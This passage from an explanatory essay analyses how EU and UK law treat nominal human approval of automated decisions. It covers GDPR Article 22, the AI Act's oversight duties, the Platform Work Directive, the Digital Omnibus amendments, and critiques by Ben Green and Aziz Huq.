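That doesn't end the dispute about nominal approval. A platform could have two employees click "confirm" after every fraud alert and claim that humans took the decisions. The directive doesn't define how much a person has to do to "take" a decision, so national courts will face the question that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced in the Uber case. But the platform will have a weaker position, because an empty review would breach the duty directly and no contract or consent could excuse it. The worker is also entitled to written reasons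 for losing the account and to a review of the decision, which provide some of the evidence that the Uber drivers lacked.

### The AI Act: what the system is for

The EU's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their purpose. The list in Annex III includes systems for selecting job applicants, assessing the creditworthiness of individuals and deciding who receives public benefits. A provider can claim an exception if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or doesn't materially influence the outcome. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people. Credit scoring is a form of profiling, so the bank's software is high-risk whether or not a clerk approves its decisions.

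The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. The organisation using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Overseers don't have to approve each result. The only exception is remote biometric identification, where the Act generally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it.

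A bank can therefore satisfy the AI Act while making solely automated decisions under the GDPR. A supervisor who watches the refusal rates, investigates unusual changes and can switch the system off may be a competent overseer, but she has not taken part in the decision about any particular applicant. The Act separately entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions based on its output, and that provision doesn't contain the word "solely".

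These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, a commentary by the law firm Noerr. The Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, gave final approval to the amending law on 29 June 2026, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

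### What the triggers have in common

| Rule | Trigger | Does a nominal approver take the system outside? | Does a real reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decision based solely on automated processing | Regulators say no; the CJEU has not ruled on it directly | Yes, unless an upstream score is itself the decision |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | No meaningful human involvement | No | Yes |
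| New York City | Score used alone, weighted most heavily or used to overrule | No | Only if other criteria weigh at least as much |
| California, privacy | Output used without human involvement as defined | No | Yes |
| California, employment | System makes or facilitates a decision | No | No |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Output materially influences a decision | No | Only if the output has little influence |
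| Platform Work Directive | System takes or supports a decision | No | No |
| AI Act | Listed purpose | No, if the system profiles people | No, if the system profiles people |

On a fair reading, none of these rules lets a nominal approver take a system outside its scope. The last column, which shows whether a real reviewer does, is more informative, because an organisation has a reason to make an empty review look real only if a real one would take the system outside the rule.

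The broader triggers may not suit every rule, because they work partly by attaching lighter duties. A legislature can require a notice or a bias audit for every decision that software supports, but it could hardly forbid all such decisions, since that would stop a careful loan officer from lending after reading a credit report. Article 22 is a prohibition, so it needs some boundary between decisions software makes and those it only supports. Legislators could still use two triggers, one imposing a duty to explain any influential score and the other imposing a stricter rule on decisions no person has really considered.

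### The UK: permission for most automated decisions

A legislator can also relax the rule's consequences instead of changing its trigger. In 2021 the British government consulted on deleting Article 22, as a task force on regulation had recommended. Most respondents opposed this, and the government kept a right to human review. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then allowed most solely automated decisions by default, where the earlier rule had prohibited them by default.

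A British controller no longer needs a contract, an authorising law or explicit consent before it lets software make a significant decision. A lender, for example, can rely on its legitimate interests if they outweigh the applicant's. It must still give the applicant safeguards, such as human intervention if she asks for it.

The old restriction still applies to decisions based wholly or partly on sensitive data. Such a decision needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or a law. A housing office that uses only income and household size can now automate its decisions much more easily. An office that assesses disability benefits uses health data, so it still has a reason to claim that an official made the decision.

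The British reform makes automation easier, but under the Act's definition, an official who only clicks "confirm" isn't meaningfully involved, so the stricter conditions still apply. This makes it harder to defend a pretence of human involvement.

### The Digital Omnibus and its changing Article 22

The European Commission proposed its own change on 19 November 2025, in a package of amendments to digital laws called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal replaced the statement of a person's right at the start of Article 22 with a rule that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing, including profiling, only where" one of the three existing exceptions applied. Those exceptions cover contracts, authorising laws and explicit consent.

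AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes this as a move away from the general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, likewise objected that the provision would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The literal difference is smaller, because a decision that software may make "only where" a condition applies is forbidden in all other cases. The new structure could still affect court rulings, because judges tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, and the CJEU relied on the article's present structure in SCHUFA.

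The important change was in the contract exception, where a decision could be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Under the 2018 guidelines, automation isn't necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists, and a human decision might be such a method. Under the Commission's wording, a bank could use software to refuse loans even if it had enough clerks to decide every application. Lawyers who, like Helbing, apply the necessity test to the decision rather than to its automation would say the bank can already do this.

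The Council's first compromise text, of February 2026, appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this. The Council of the EU's explanatory note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), announced a second text that reinstated an amendment but preserved the prohibition, as several governments had demanded. According to the note, the three exceptions "remain as under the GDPR", and the clarification about contracts appears only in recital 38, part of the explanatory preamble.

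The Council of the EU's drafts of 21 May and 22 June, *Digital Omnibus* (2026) and *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), follow that plan. With the Commission's deleted words removed, Article 22(1) again gives the data subject "the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision with significant effects, "unless such processing" meets one of the three conditions. The article no longer includes the Commission's phrase beginning "regardless of whether", but Recital 38 contains the same idea, explaining that a controller may automate a decision that a human could also take.

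Under the present Article 22(2), the test is whether the *decision* is necessary for the contract. The Council's version replaces "decision" with "processing". Taken alone, this could mean that the automation itself has to be necessary, which is stricter than Helbing's reading of the current law. Recital 38 suggests otherwise, but a recital only helps courts interpret an article and can't override it, so the attempt to create legal certainty may produce another dispute.

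The governments agreed their negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, two weeks after a failed attempt. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, identifies the text as document 14756/26. The late changes he describes concerned trade secrets and a report on burdens for small companies, so the mandate probably keeps the June approach to Article 22. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, though the German objections he reports were about other parts of the package.

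None of this is law. When the Council agreed its position, the European Parliament did not have one, and its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl reports that Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, after which the two institutions have to negotiate a common text.

Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's drafts up to June define "solely" or specify how much a human must contribute. A bank that has a clerk confirm every refusal could still argue that its refusals are not solely automated.

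### Whether permission removes the motive

A controller may add a nominal approver because no exception permits it to automate the decision, or because it wants to avoid the safeguards that come with an exception. Permitting automation in more cases removes only the first reason.

Suppose a bank issues 10,000 refusals a week. A clerk who confirms each one in ten seconds needs about 28 hours. Now suppose the bank instead admits that software makes the decisions. If 5% of the refused applicants ask for a review and each review takes half an hour, its staff need 250 hours. Confirming every refusal takes less staff time unless fewer than about 56 people a week ask for a review. If the bank admits that software decides, it also has to explain how the software works, and it may object to that more than to the extra staff time.

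Making it legally easier to automate decisions therefore doesn't make rubber-stamping pointless. Under the Commission's proposal, a bank could still argue that a clerk had made the decision. The British definition comes closer to making rubber-stamping pointless, because a bank that uses nominal approval still owes the safeguards and gains from pretending only if it isn't caught.

Whether applicants gain or lose depends on what their bank did before. If it rubber-stamped refusals, an honest switch to automation would give applicants a right to a review that they had been denied. But at a bank whose clerks really read the files, the switch would replace human review before a refusal with human review afterwards, only for those who ask. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal. If the bank's applicants behave similarly, 9,500 of the 10,000 would lose the earlier review and never use the later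 one.

The Digital Omnibus could also make it harder to find out which kind of bank it is. The Commission proposed letting a controller refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abused the right for purposes other than protecting her data. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work, and a company might have argued that a driver who wanted evidence for a lawsuit had the wrong purpose. Netzpolitik.org's topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* describes a study by the European Trade Union Institute that finds the proposal would weaken workers' data protection. The Council's drafts are safer for drivers because they require the controller to demonstrate an "abusive intention", although the parties could still dispute what counts as abusive.

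### Insisting on a real reviewer

Data protection authorities want human involvement to be real wherever a controller relies on it, though they don't demand a person in every decision. An employer can't claim the legal benefits of human review if its reviewer doesn't actually review the decisions.

One reason to require meaningful human review is that a clerk can consider facts the software doesn't have, such as an applicant's new job. A clerk who has read the file can also explain her decision later. If the law accepted her signature alone, controllers would soon stop paying for the review.

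The main difficulty is enforcement, because a written procedure doesn't show whether the clerks follow it. The authorities will have a chance to check in 2027, when the European Data Protection Board's coordinated enforcement action will focus on automated decisions in recruitment, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*. If the authorities only send employers a questionnaire, they will mostly collect descriptions of procedures, which Uber could also provide.

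A critic can also fully agree with the authorities about nominal approval but doubt that their criteria produce anything better. People with authority, training and time still follow bad advice in some experiments and ignore good advice in others.

### Requiring proof that oversight works

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, starts from that evidence in a 2022 article that examines 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He doubts that people can do what these policies expect. He also thinks the policies do harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and point to the official who supervises it. If something goes wrong, the official takes the blame for a system she didn't choose and couldn't correct.

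Green would shift the burden to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm in a decision before doing so. If the agency relies on human oversight, it would have to present evidence that the oversight works. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could go ahead only after a democratic process had approved it.

This rule would have required a trial of the Polish employment service's system before it started in 2014. If counsellors in the trial had changed as few results as they did later, the service could have presented them as a safeguard only by showing that the software was almost never wrong. Under Article 22, by contrast, the argument would be about whether the counsellors' involvement was enough, and it would begin only after the system had sorted people.

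Staff at the American child-welfare hotline noticed many wrong scores, which seems to contradict Green's pessimism but is compatible with his proposal, since an agency with such results would have the evidence he wants. A more serious objection is that trial results may not last. Counsellors know that someone is watching during a trial, and may work differently two years later with 234 clients each. An agency would have to repeat the test, and a single approval at the start wouldn't guarantee that it did.

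The democratic part is also hard to transfer to a private lender. A regulator could demand the evidence in place of a public body, at least for large lenders, but it would need many more staff. The AI Act takes a modest step in this direction by requiring a provider to design for human oversight, but it does not require the provider to prove in advance that a bank's overseers catch errors.

### Permitting automation with safeguards

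The British government and much of industry prefer to allow automation and correct its mistakes afterwards. On this view, a fast decision by tested software is often good for the applicant too, and a compulsory human step delays everyone to help the few whose decisions are wrong. Only people who object to the result need a review, and a reviewer who knows the objection has an easier task than one searching 10,000 files for unknown errors.

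Business groups see the current rule as an obstacle even where an exception probably applies, because a company can't be certain a regulator will agree that the automation is "necessary". Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business confederation, complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council's retreat from the Commission's GDPR proposals takes the package in entirely the wrong direction.

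The argument about targeted reviews is a good one, and it fits small, reversible decisions well. Its weakness is that it relies on people to ask for a review. An applicant can't object to an error she doesn't know about, and a vague letter gives her little reason to suspect one. People who are ill, busy or unfamiliar with the language may be the least likely to complain and the most likely to have an unusual file. Delay also matters, because a driver whose account the software blocks loses income until someone reopens it, as in the cases behind the €825 million fine on Uber.

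A legislature can reduce these problems without restoring the prohibition. It could delay the effect of serious decisions until the time for objecting has passed, or require the controller to review a random sample of decisions and reopen similar cases when it finds an error. Neither the British Act nor the Omnibus drafts make either measure a general requirement.

### Doubting that a human decision is better

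Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, questions whether people should have a general right to a human decision at all. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers four possible justifications and finds that none supports such a right. They are that human decisions are more accurate overall, that people have an interest in participating and receiving reasons, that the state owes them individual and reasoned treatment, and that machine decisions harm society more widely.

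Huq argues largely by comparing machines with actual people. A clerk may be tired or prejudiced, and she may have thought of her reasons after deciding. If the software is more accurate, a right to have the clerk decide is a right to a worse decision. Huq instead proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce and which would include protection against discrimination.

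Calibration means that predicted risks match what happens. If a bank's software predicts a 10% risk of default for each of 1,000 applicants, about 100 of them should default. A court can use the bank's records to test calibration, but not to test a clerk's state of mind.

But a score that is well calibrated across 1,000 people can be badly wrong about one of them. If the 10% group includes a woman whose file contains a stranger's debts, removing her would hardly change the group's default rate, so the test would not reveal the mistake. She needs someone to correct her file, but that person doesn't have to decide the whole application. Her case therefore supports a right to have errors corrected more clearly than a right to a human decision.

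Some people would want a human decision even if it were no more accurate. A worker who loses her livelihood may feel entitled to have somebody consider her case and take responsibility for the result. Huq doubts that this interest requires a human decision-maker in general, since an institution can give reasons and hear objections even when a machine decides. The drafters of the Platform Work Directive evidently thought it does require one when a worker stands to lose her account.

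Huq's position does not support nominal approval. If a machine makes better decisions than a person, the organisation should say that the machine decides, so that courts and auditors can test it. A clerk's signature makes that test harder to demand and does not make the decision more accurate.
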